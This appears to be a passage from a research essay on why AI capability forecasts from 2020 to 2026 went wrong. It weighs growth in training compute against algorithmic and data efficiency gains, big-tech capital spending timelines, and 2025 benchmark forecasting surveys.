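All of these estimates come from models that companies chose to build, which can bias the results. Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that labs decide how much compute and data to use after seeing how good their methods are. Suppose a lab with excellent methods uses a smaller training set because it is already ahead, while a weaker rival makes up the difference with more data. Comparing the two labs would make data seem to help very little, so a statistical fit would attribute too much of the improvement over the years to algorithms.

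The fit can also underestimate algorithmic progress. If the labs with the best methods also have the most data, the fit attributes gains from algorithms to data. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress was 45% a year. The fit estimated 93% when better methods were paired with less data and 16.5% when they were paired with more.

Some evidence suggests that the original estimate was too high. In experiments that hold algorithms fixed, the exponent that measures the benefit of data is about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04 by fitting historical models. Taken at face value, the gap means that they overstated the growth rate about ninefold, so a threefold yearly gain would shrink to about 12%. Cotra would then have been too optimistic about algorithms, and her forecast of effective compute would have been nearly right.

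Whitfill presents the factor of nine as a first pass, since the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. The factor is also hard to reconcile with direct comparisons. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and came out five years later. At 12% a year, methods would have improved less than twofold over those five years, but the newer model does far better on MMLU. Epoch AI puts the implied gain at two- to fivefold a year, though the newer model may have learned from a larger one, which would make the comparison overstate the gain. The Rosetta Stone estimate is also less likely to mix the effect of compute with that of better methods, because it measures the effect of compute within families of models that share the same methods.

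### Data, architecture and reasoning

Better training data probably explains more of the gain than better network design, at least for small models. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), Patel and Han trained small models on combinations of published model recipes and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the compute needed for a given score on some fairly easy tests by a factor of 12.0, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. On a log scale, data accounted for about two-thirds of the combined gain.

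Changing both at once reduced the compute needed by only about 15-fold, well short of the 44-fold expected from multiplying the two separate savings. That is a gain of 1.57-fold a year over six years. With Alexander's growth rates, an efficiency gain that slow would make compute the main cause of Cotra and Davidson's error, accounting for 57% of it.

But Patel and Han's largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, at least ten million times less than GPT-4.5. They didn't test text written by experts or generated by other models, and their experiment covered only pretraining. The bias runs in both directions, though, because they suspect that careful data filtering matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from almost anything.

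They also think the main value of newer designs was to make huge training runs possible, by keeping them stable and within memory limits. A compute forecast already accounts for this, because anyone who predicts a run of 10²⁶ FLOP assumes that somebody will make it work.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, estimates progress from a single case. A small model called nanochat matches GPT-2 and costs about $73 to train, compared with $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. The post guesses that this 600-fold saving consists of 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 2.5-fold from code tuned to that hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms and 8-fold from better data. Algorithms and data together account for a 40-fold saving over seven years, or 1.7-fold a year. The post's author claims no expertise in training language models, and GPT-2 is an easy target to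 match, but the yearly rate is close to Patel and Han's.

Researchers have much less evidence about post-training and longer reasoning, and developers publish too little about their post-training compute for anyone to work out a yearly rate of improvement. In the estimates collected for Epoch AI's review, the earliest reasoning models improved on science and mathematics tests by about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have achieved. Individual post-training techniques were usually equivalent to a five- to thirtyfold increase in training compute. According to the review, capabilities had also recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, so the gains from these methods are probably large.

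### Gains that appear only at large scale

Better algorithms, data and training methods have improved small models perhaps 1.6-fold a year and frontier models three- to sixfold. The view that compute neglect was the main cause of forecast misses can explain this gap well, because some innovations help more when a developer has more compute.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested this by undoing a small modern transformer's improvements one at a time and measuring how much extra compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements cut the compute needed by less than twofold. Together, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer, they cut it 7.9-fold. Even with generous allowances for things they didn't test, such as better data, the total stayed below 100-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

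They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. To reach an easy loss target, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute. For a harder target it needed 29 times less. Extending the two curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for compute budgets in 2023, gives 352-fold. Rebalancing model size against data adds 3.7-fold at that scale, and everything else adds 2.6-fold:

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

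The extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude, since the LSTM experiments stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 352 could be well off.

Someone who knew the compute path would largely have seen the transformer's gains coming. By 2020 the transformer was three years old, and Kaplan and colleagues had published its scaling law. A forecaster who followed that curve with the right compute would have captured the growing advantage over LSTMs without considering LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues point out that measured progress also depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger transformers of one modern type seems to improve by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with an ordinary transformer.

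The rebalancing is different because it corrected a mistake in Kaplan's advice about how to use a compute budget, a mistake that no compute forecast would have revealed.

Measured against a 2017 transformer, the remaining gains by 2023 come to roughly tenfold, or about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, effective compute would have grown 5.4-fold a year rather than 10.7-fold, against Cotra and Davidson's forecast of 3.6-fold. Compute's share of their error would rise from 23% to 64%, which helps the compute account considerably, but only because most of the error would disappear. Something else would then have to explain why capabilities improved so quickly. The obvious candidates are better data, reinforcement learning and reasoning, which these experiments leave out.

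*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the dependence on scale with an extreme case:

capability = min(A, T) × T

where T is training compute and A is the quality of the available algorithms. While A is ahead of T, capability grows with the square of compute, so a fourfold increase in compute brings a sixteenfold gain. A forecaster who knew this rule could derive the whole gain from the compute path. She would also have to know that better algorithms were waiting for more compute, which is a fact about algorithms.

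The same paper raises the possibility that researchers developed methods suited to large scale because they were scaling up. Even if that is true, someone forecasting in 2020 would still have had to guess how well that research would go.

### Compute as the source of new ideas

The generous version of the replacement test assumed that extra compute also speeds up research, with each doubling of compute bringing about 0.9 doublings of efficiency. That is too high by Whitfill and colleagues' own figures. When they add human researchers to their model, using an estimate that labour makes up about two-thirds of OpenAI's research input, each doubling of compute brings only about 0.3 doublings of efficiency. With this lower figure, compute's share of the growth error falls from 44% to 30% on Alexander's rates and from about 90% to 62% for Davidson. Compute would still be the main cause of Davidson's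 growth error.

The link itself is an assumption, though. Their experiments on Llama and Qwen models held algorithms fixed, so they couldn't test it.

If efficiency growth is linked to compute growth, a forecaster in 2020 would have had to estimate the strength of that link from the data then available. OpenAI's 2018 analysis found that training compute was doubling every 3.5 months, or growing about elevenfold a year, while Hernandez and Brown found that image classifiers became 1.7 times as efficient each year. Together these figures imply about 0.22 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of compute. If the forecaster had also known that compute would actually grow about fourfold a year, she would have predicted that efficiency would grow 1.4-fold a year, compared with the 1.3-fold that Cotra assumed.

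The forecaster would also have needed to track a company's total research and development compute. Whitfill and colleagues assume, in one version of their model, that training takes a tenth of it, so someone who tracked only the largest training runs would have seen a small part of what supposedly drives the ideas.

### Frontier models that track compute

The most direct support for the compute account comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and fitted

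log-odds of score = constant + β × log(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The period term measures improvements shared by the whole field, and the developer term measures what one company does better than others (the "secret sauce"). Compute explains only 32% of the differences among all 809 models but 80% to 90% at the frontier, where growth in compute alone is enough to account for the whole rise in the top score.

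This result depends on which models represent the frontier. If it held for the frontier in general, a forecaster who knew how training compute would grow would have needed to know little else. The comparison runs from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, which used nearly 5,000 times as much training compute. Frontier compute usually takes five to six years to grow that much, but these models came out less than two years apart. Llama 2 was well behind the frontier when it came out, since OpenAI had already released GPT-4, so much of the increase is the gap between a mid-sized open model and the largest training run in the world.

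GPT-4.5 is also an odd end point. It scores 2.09 on the Rosetta Stone scale, below the reasoning models o1 (2.28) and o3-mini (2.29), which OpenAI had already released. Choosing it leaves out the models whose gains came most from new training methods.

The period term is more useful for judging forecasts, and it is consistent with the other estimates. Mertens and colleagues find that shared progress reduced the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between the first period and the last. The midpoints of those periods are about 1.6 years apart, so efficiency grew about 3.5-fold a year. With compute growing four- to fivefold a year, algorithms account for 44% to 47% of a year's progress. For difficult mathematics problems, they find an 11-fold reduction over the same time, or about 4.4-fold a year.

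Knowing a model's compute also leaves a lot of uncertainty about how good it will be. Even after adjusting for developer and release date, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency are 41 times as compute-efficient as models at the 10th.

### Whether reinforcement learning and reasoning count as compute

Reinforcement learning and letting a model think for longer both take compute. A defender of the compute-neglect explanation can therefore argue that the gains since 2024 came from compute and are misclassified in the efficiency estimates.

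Reinforcement learning already counts as training compute, but that compute may explain only part of the gain. Early reasoning models brought a tenfold improvement. If reinforcement learning added a tenth to the compute of the original training run, the extra compute would explain 4% of that gain on a log scale. If it doubled the total, it would explain 30%. The rest comes from the discovery that this kind of training works so well.

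Scale mattered for that discovery. Epoch AI argues that reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, even if somebody had thought of it then. A forecaster could perhaps have inferred from the growth in compute that models would one day be large enough to benefit, but not what the method would be or what year it would start to work.

Inference compute is harder to classify. The efficiency estimates leave it out, so a reasoning model that uses little training compute and a lot of inference compute looks extremely efficient. This is a problem for anyone estimating what a result costs, because the developer has moved part of the cost from training to use. It may matter less to someone asking whether a model can do a task at all, because the cost of running a single task is often small.

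The extra inference compute came from a decision to run models differently, which was hard to predict from the size of training runs. GPT-4o, from May 2024, scores 1.77 on the Rosetta Stone scale, and o1, from that December, scores 2.28 at its highest reasoning setting, a gain of 0.51. Over those seven months, training compute growing 4.5-fold a year would have added about 0.15, and the steady improvement in efficiency would have added another 0.17.

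## Whether spending rose before or after the surprising results

Technology companies now spend heavily on AI. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the planned capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft (on long-lived assets such as buildings, servers and chips) and gets $720 billion to $740 billion for 2026, nearly three times the 2024 total. A forecaster who didn't see that increase coming overlooked something very large, but most of it came after GPT-3, Minerva, ChatGPT and GPT-4 had already outpaced people's forecasts, so it can't have produced those results.

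Spending also takes time to affect results, because a developer has to buy chips, install them and then train for months. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the time to build a gigawatt-scale data centre at about two years. Spending that helps explain a result from mid-2022 would therefore have to show up by about 2021. Forecasters in 2021 also could not have extrapolated a surge that began in 2023.

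### A chronology from 2012 to 2026

The capital-spending figures below come mostly from company filings. The annual series starts with Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2021) and continues in the 2022, 2024 and 2025 editions and the *2025 Retrospective*. It covers Amazon, Google and Microsoft, plus Meta from 2023. The totals include everything these companies build, including Amazon's warehouses. The 2017 figure comes from Mission Critical's *Hyperscale CAPEX Reached $22 Billion In Q4 And Is Still Growing Rapidly* and covers all large data-centre operators, so it isn't comparable with the later figures.

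Training costs are less certain, because developers rarely publish them and researchers count them differently. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) spread the price of the hardware over its useful life, then added each training run's share to the cost of its energy. GPT-4 cost $40 million by that method. Estimates based on rental prices are about twice as high on average, and buying GPT-4's hardware would have cost about $800 million.

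The GPT-3 figure is an estimate by the cloud company Lambda, quoted in Meyer (2024), *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*. The range for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system, comes from Carey (2018), *Interpreting AI compute trends*, and its upper end includes trial runs. Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4 is $490 million, whether calculated from rental prices or from the cost of hardware and power.

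| Year | Large training run and estimated cost | Capital spending by big cloud companies | Surprising results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet, two gaming graphics cards for under a week | – | AlexNet wins an image-recognition contest |
| 2017 | AlphaGo Zero, $3–10 million | Almost $75bn (all large operators) | AlphaGo Zero masters Go without human games |
| 2019 | – | $73.5bn (three companies) | – |
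| 2020 | GPT-3, about $4.6 million | $97bn (three) | GPT-3 (May) |
| 2021 | – | $124bn (three) | – |
| 2022 | PaLM, about $25 million at 2020 prices | $127bn (three) | Minerva (June), ChatGPT (November) |
| 2023 | GPT-4, $40 million, trained in 2022 | $127bn (three), $155bn with Meta | GPT-4 (March) |
| 2024 | GPT-4.5, about $400 million, released in 2025 | $251bn (four) | o1, the first reasoning model (September) |
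| 2025 | Grok 4, $490 million | $416bn (four) | Gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad (July) |
| 2026 | Record still about ten times GPT-4's cost in July | $720–740bn (four, planned) | – |

The last cost entry comes from Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, who tracks the record in Epoch's data.

Capital spending was flat when Minerva, ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared. The three companies spent about 2% more in 2022 than in 2021, and no more in 2023 than in 2022. With Meta included, spending then grew 62% in 2024 and 66% in 2025. Epoch AI adds Oracle to the group and finds that spending grew 72% a year from the second quarter of 2023, just after GPT-4's release, to the end of 2025.

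The three companies' spending, however, had grown by about 30% a year from 2019 to 2021. Anyone who extrapolated that trend in early 2022 would have forecast about $353 billion for 2025, close to the $344 billion the companies actually spent. The total was therefore predictable for a while, but partly for the wrong reason, because Amazon had greatly expanded its retail business during the pandemic. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2023) attributes Amazon's 9% spending cut in 2022 to the end of that expansion. The growth had stopped by October 2022, when the XPT's superforecasters gave their final estimate of $35 million for the largest training run of 2024.

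### Training compute and capital spending are different series

The investment boom and the growth of training compute are different things, though people often treat them as the same. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) had already separated them, arguing that the compute used to train a single model, rather than the capacity of the biggest data centre, is the best guide to how powerful that model will be.

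Training compute has grown about fivefold a year for more than a decade. OpenAI calculated that AlexNet took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train. Just under 13 years later, Grok 4, the largest run on Epoch AI's list, took about 5 × 10²⁶, a billion times as much. Epoch's fit for leading language models since 2020 also gives fivefold growth a year, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold.

The record for training compute rose unevenly, but it did not jump after ChatGPT. AlphaGo Zero used about 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet had five years earlier, while GPT-3, two and a half years after AlphaGo Zero, used only twice as much again. If GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, training compute grew roughly 4.5-fold a year between GPT-3 and GPT-4 and 3.9-fold a year between GPT-4 and Grok 4. These are estimates for closed models, so the difference between the two rates means little. But if an investment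 boom had transformed the largest training runs, the second rate should have been clearly higher.

Training costs have been growing slightly faster. Cottier and colleagues found that they grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 to 2023. From GPT-4 to Grok 4 they grew about 2.9-fold a year, and Epoch AI's dashboard now gives 3.5-fold. The comparison with the superforecasters used 2.5-fold, so a higher rate would make the superforecasters' error on spending larger. Cottier and colleagues extrapolated their trend to a billion-dollar training run by the start of 2027. They also quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who expected developers to spend close to that on a single run in 2024. The published estimates for GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 are about half that amount.

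Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, training compute grew more than sixtyfold, while the three companies' capital spending rose by 31% from 2020 to 2022. Compute could grow so much faster than spending because even the largest training runs were tiny compared with the companies' budgets. GPT-4's hardware cost $800 million, equivalent to 0.6% of the three companies' capital spending in 2022, and the training run itself cost the equivalent of 0.03%. Developers also trained for longer, which doesn't require more chips. Epoch AI estimates that the length of frontier training runs has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that longer runs accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

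A perfect forecast of capital spending would therefore have predicted training compute poorly. It still would, since Epoch AI finds that most AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading labs, and those labs need much of their share to serve customers and run experiments.

Total capital spending also does not show when companies turned to AI. According to *Trends in AI*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, then about 2.5-fold a year. Total spending was flat in 2023, so companies must have bought AI chips with money they would otherwise have spent on other things. This moves the start of the AI build-out from 2024 to 2023, which is still after ChatGPT's release.

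### What anyone could read in 2018

Forecasters could learn from public sources that training compute was growing fast. In May 2018, OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012 (some early readers used 3.5). Before 2012 it had doubled about every two years, in line with Moore's law. OpenAI's researchers counted the operations in each model where they could. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by the speed of each chip and the length of the run, usually assuming that the chips ran at a third of their capacity.

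OpenAI attributed the growth in training compute mainly to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. The largest runs used hardware that cost single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. Most neural network compute was used to run finished models, so companies could move some of it to training. OpenAI warned against being confident that the trend would stop soon.

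The trend slowed almost immediately. In 2022, Epoch's researchers published a larger dataset that put the doubling time since about 2010 at six months. At that rate, compute grows 64-fold in three years, compared with about 1,500-fold at OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time. A forecaster who trusted OpenAI's trend would have expected too much compute, as the size of PaLM, the model behind Minerva, showed.

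### The same trend as a reason to expect a slowdown

Some people who studied the trend closely concluded that it would soon end. Two months after OpenAI's analysis, Carey worked out how long anyone could afford to keep it going:

years left = log₁₀(largest affordable budget ÷ current cost) × years per tenfold rise in cost

Carey started from a cost of $10 million for AlphaGo Zero. Compute was growing tenfold a year and chips were getting cheaper much more slowly, so the cost would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. The richest technology companies could perhaps spend $20 billion, 2,000 times as much, which would sustain the growth for about 3.5 to 4.5 years. The US government could spend $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, and sustain it for five or six years. Specialised chips that made compute another thousand times cheaper would add three or four years. Carey's overall range was 3.5 to 10 years.

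Carey called these figures upper bounds, and the trend broke long before anyone ran out of money. GPT-3 cost less than a thousandth of the $20 billion that he thought a company could afford.

OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman was more optimistic. Carey notes that Brockman told a congressional committee that OpenAI expected the trend to last another five years on existing hardware technology. The researcher Ben Garfinkel had also noticed the growth in compute, but it made him less optimistic about AI. *On AI and Compute* summarises his argument that if recent progress had taken a 300,000-fold increase in compute, then a given increase produced less progress than people had thought, and adding more might not achieve much.

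The slowdown was visible by 2021. *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) pointed out that the largest training run had grown by less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten doublings in the three years before that. Returning to the earlier trend would have required a training run 100 times larger than GPT-3's, costing $200 million to $1.5 billion.

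In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) made the fullest case for a slowdown. They calculated that if the trend OpenAI reported continued, a training run would cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13 billion) by May 2023, and more than annual US GDP by 2026. Cheaper chips would delay that by less than a year. By the end of 2025, a single model would also need every AI chip in every cloud data centre for three years. They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years, if it hadn't already.

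They were right about the 3.4-month trend, but they also expected future progress to depend much more on better algorithms and hardware than on much larger training runs. They suggested that GPT-4 was taking so long because OpenAI had turned to adapting GPT-3 for products, but OpenAI trained GPT-4 that same year.

Lohn and Musser had even calculated that a hypothetical GPT-4 with 100 times as many parameters as GPT-3 would need at least 450,000 petaFLOPS-days and cost about $200 million. The real GPT-4 seems to have used roughly half that compute and, by Cottier and colleagues' estimate, cost a fifth as much. So Lohn and Musser had a reasonable idea of how large the next training run might be and still expected a slowdown. They mistakenly treated a fall from elevenfold annual growth as a sign that scaling was nearly over, when fourfold or fivefold growth was still extremely fast.

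In 2022, Epoch AI's researchers repeated Carey's calculation with the six-month doubling time and found that growth at that pace could last another 8 to 18 years. But Epoch projected that the largest run of 2025 would use about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with an upper limit of 1.4 × 10²⁶. Grok 4 used six times the central figure. Epoch described the projection as an extrapolation of past trends and not a prediction, but it shows that even a careful extrapolation could fall well below the real figure. Cotra's 2020 forecast of the budget for a 2025 run implied about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which was much closer to what Grok 4 used.

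### How results attracted money

Microsoft was the first of the big companies to respond to ChatGPT, because it was already OpenAI's partner. According to Platformonomics, its capital spending rose 45% in 2023. Meta and Amazon Web Services cut theirs that year. Google declared an internal "code red" after ChatGPT, but took more than a year to noticeably speed up construction. In 2024, capital spending rose 40% at Meta, 63% at Google and 83% at Microsoft, and it doubled at Amazon Web Services.

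An analyst at Synergy Research Group told CIO Dive that spending and new capacity had "ballooned" since ChatGPT's launch. The companies also began to spend a larger share of their revenue on capital projects. Ramaswamy, in *Big Tech's Capex Gusher Tops Last Oil Spree*, estimates that the share for the big four averaged 12.7% in 2021 and 17.2% in 2024. In 2025 it reached 39% at Microsoft and 44% at Meta. S&P Global (2026) finds that the same four companies and Oracle made up 13% of S&P 500 capital spending in 2020 and 30% in 2025.

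The spending boom has continued even where it hurts the companies' finances. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion in 2026, although its free cash flow over the past year was minus $42.4 billion. Microsoft expects to spend about $170 billion, and its finance chief says that demand still exceeds supply. AI developers have increased their budgets even faster. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

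If successful products attract investment, forecasters may predict low spending because they have low expectations of AI, as the superforecasters may have done. Telling a forecaster in 2021 the correct budgets for 2024 would have improved her forecast, but partly because a large budget strongly suggests that the technology worked.

The spending boom can also help explain later results. Once companies had the extra chips, they could train larger models, run more experiments and let models reason for longer. Forecasts about 2025 and 2026 therefore need to be considered separately from forecasts about 2022.

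### The money that came first

Some large investments came before the results that surprised the public. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, ten months before GPT-3 and more than three years before ChatGPT. The investment was over 200 times what GPT-3 cost to train. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 on what Lohn and Musser describe as effectively one of the world's five largest supercomputers. Anyone who read the news in 2019 could have worked out that OpenAI would soon be able to afford much larger models.

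A good forecaster might also have expected success to attract money without knowing when that success would come. Cotra forecast much larger budgets in 2020, so the superforecasters' forecast of $35 million is hard to excuse. They could have reached a much higher figure from Microsoft's investment alone, without predicting ChatGPT.

How far the reply helps the compute-neglect explanation depends on the date of the miss.

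**GPT-3, May 2020.** Early funding made this model possible, and someone who followed only language models might have been surprised by its size. Branwen had guessed the size to within a factor of two and was still surprised by what the model could do.

The reply doesn't explain the MATH and MMLU results of June 2022, because the models that set both records used less compute than the public trends implied.

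**ChatGPT, November 2022.** OpenAI made ChatGPT by further training a model from its GPT-3.5 series for conversation. That model had finished its main training early in 2022. People were most surprised by how many of them wanted to use ChatGPT, which they couldn't have learned from a forecast of training budgets.

GPT-4, released in March 2023, is the best case for the reply. OpenAI trained it before the boom, on hardware worth nearly as much as Microsoft's original investment, and its training compute was in line with the long-run trend. Forecasters who expected only slightly larger models could have anticipated its scale, so compute neglect may well explain much of the crowd's error on MMLU in 2023.

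The first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1. Chip purchases had been rising for more than a year by then, so the boom could have contributed. However, the largest sums went to other models. OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5 between May and September 2024, on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips according to Epoch AI. A forecaster who knew OpenAI's budget exactly would therefore have focused on GPT-4.5 rather than o1. Since September 2024, Epoch AI's capability index, the ECI, has risen by 14 points a year at the frontier, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

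The Olympiad gold medal, which the XPT superforecasters had thought very unlikely, came in July 2025, two years into the boom. Late spending could have contributed more to this result than to any other benchmark miss, and someone who expected success to attract money would have had the greatest advantage in forecasting it. But the medal also depended on reasoning methods that nobody had published in 2022. Researchers can't separate the effects of spending and methods without knowing how much compute went into the winning systems, and the developers haven't released those figures.

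## Forecasts for 2025 and 2026 by people who followed compute trends

By the start of 2025, anyone forecasting AI could look up how fast training compute was growing. Epoch AI published the trend along with estimates for individual models, and the big technology companies announced their capital budgets every quarter. Many people who followed these figures still misjudged what AI would do next. Their forecasts show what errors people make even when they are unlikely to have neglected compute.

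### One-year forecasts that were mostly close

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest ran a public survey on where AI would be at the end of that year. Epoch AI reviewed the 421 responses. AI Digest had found most of the forecasters through X and its own newsletter, and they expected much faster progress than most people do. Half of them thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Ajeya Cotra came third.

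| Benchmark | Task | Score at time of survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning research (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real software bugs | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Hacking-competition problems | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics with checkable answers | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

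Two medians were almost exactly right and one was too high. The Cybench median was the furthest off, at 20 points too low. In log-odds, the forecasters expected only about half the gain that occurred. Few of them explained their answers, but Epoch found two likely reasons among those who did. Some thought the problems looked hard and did not extrapolate earlier scores. Others expected companies not to report high scores, since a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny.

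These results are weaker evidence about compute neglect than they seem, because a one-year forecast leaves little room to misjudge compute growth. Training compute usually grows four- to fivefold a year, so someone who expected it only to double in 2025 would have been off by little more than one doubling.

The FrontierMath answers are more revealing, because OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 while the survey was open, raising the best score from 2% to 24%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* points out that o3 had already beaten, a year early, the median forecast of people who answered before the announcement. Those early forecasts ended up about 30 points too low, while the later ones were about 10 points too high.

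The announcement told forecasters nothing new about chips or budgets. By Epoch AI's estimate, o3's reinforcement learning took about a tenth as much compute as its pretraining, so even a forecaster who knew o3's exact FLOP count would have had little reason to expect the jump. The early forecasters were missing the news that this kind of training worked so well on mathematics. (The early and late groups were different people, and o3 scored only 18.7% at best when Epoch tested it.)

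The survey's worst miss was on the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one was about $6.4 billion. But many forecasters also expected revenue to grow two- or threefold, and it grew 4.8-fold. Revenue helps pay for compute, so this error could have led them to underestimate later training budgets. They still got most of the benchmarks for the same year about right.

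### Predicting from compute or from the calendar

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared compute with a model's release date as predictors of agent capabilities. Agents are models that use tools to work through multi-step tasks.

They tested six methods, each starting from either a model's pretraining compute or its release date. Two of the methods predicted a benchmark score directly from that input, using an S-shaped curve. The other four first predicted a general measure of capability, either PC-1 or Elo, and then converted it into a benchmark score. PC-1 is the single number that best summarises a model's results on many tests. Elo is a rating based on people's votes between the answers of two chatbots.

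To test the methods, Pimpale and colleagues fitted them to older models and predicted the scores of newer ones, using 38 models in all. The table gives the typical error for the best models, in percentage points.

| General measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The most accurate method used the date and no information about compute. Pimpale and colleagues think the date works well because it reflects both larger training runs and better algorithms. Compute was the better predictor when they predicted the scores of all models, not just the best ones, with a typical error of 10.2 points compared with 14.6 for the date. There are few frontier models to test on, and some of the test periods lasted only two months, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

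A footnote in the paper explains why compute can mislead even a careful forecaster. Suppose she fits a curve from training compute to benchmark score for one family of models, such as the different sizes of Llama 3.1, and extends it to next year's compute. The result is the score this year's methods would achieve in a bigger training run. But next year's models will belong to a new family with better methods and data, so her prediction will be too low. If efficiency grows three- to sixfold a year, a two-year forecast made this way leaves out a 9- to 36-fold efficiency gain, however accurate her compute figures are.

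For their own forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues had to use release dates and Elo, because developers no longer disclose the training compute of most frontier models. They forecast that by January 2026 the best agents would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified and 66% on Cybench. The actual scores were 80.9% and 82%. The survey's forecasters also guessed too high on SWE-bench and too low on Cybench.

Pimpale and colleagues were furthest off on RE-Bench, where they forecast 0.73 and the best score was 1.13. Agents matched human experts about a year before the forecast date of around December 2026. The comparison is a little unfair, since they assumed little effort would go into getting the most out of the models, and the 1.13 covers only five of the seven tasks. They had also warned that their forecasts might be too conservative. They had fitted almost all their curves to models from before reasoning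 training, and they left out the growing use of inference compute.

### The acceleration of 2024

AI progress had sped up shortly before these forecasts, though few people could be sure of it at the time. Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the record score on its Capabilities Index from December 2021 to December 2025, allowing them to meet at any date. In the best fit, they met in April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before then and by 15.5 afterwards, about 90% faster.

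Only 17 models set a record in those four years, so the exact numbers are uncertain. The 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold, and it could have started any time from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch did not compare the two lines with a smooth curve, so the change may have been gradual. METR's time horizon also sped up, growing about 40% faster from October 2024.

If training compute had started to grow much faster at about that time, that would support the compute explanation. Epoch published compute estimates for some of the models, and the table adds PaLM's known figure.

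| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 115 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 130 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |

Between PaLM and GPT-4, compute grew about eightfold and the index rose 11 points. The index rose 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, though compute grew only 2.4-fold. Growth in the largest training runs did not speed up after GPT-4. The estimate of GPT-5's compute is very uncertain, ranging from 2 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but even the top of that range implies growth of about sixfold a year since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, only slightly faster than the usual four- to fivefold.

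Compute would have needed to grow far faster than that to cause the acceleration by itself. Suppose the index rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, and that before 2024 compute grew 4.5-fold a year and efficiency threefold. Effective compute then grew 13.5-fold a year. For the index to rise 1.85 times as fast, effective compute would have to grow by

13.5^1.85 ≈ 123-fold a year

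With efficiency still growing threefold, training compute would have had to grow about 41-fold a year. Nothing in Epoch's estimates comes close.

The timing fits reasoning models better. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each predicted later models. On three of the measures, the best fit was one straight line for reasoning models and another for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

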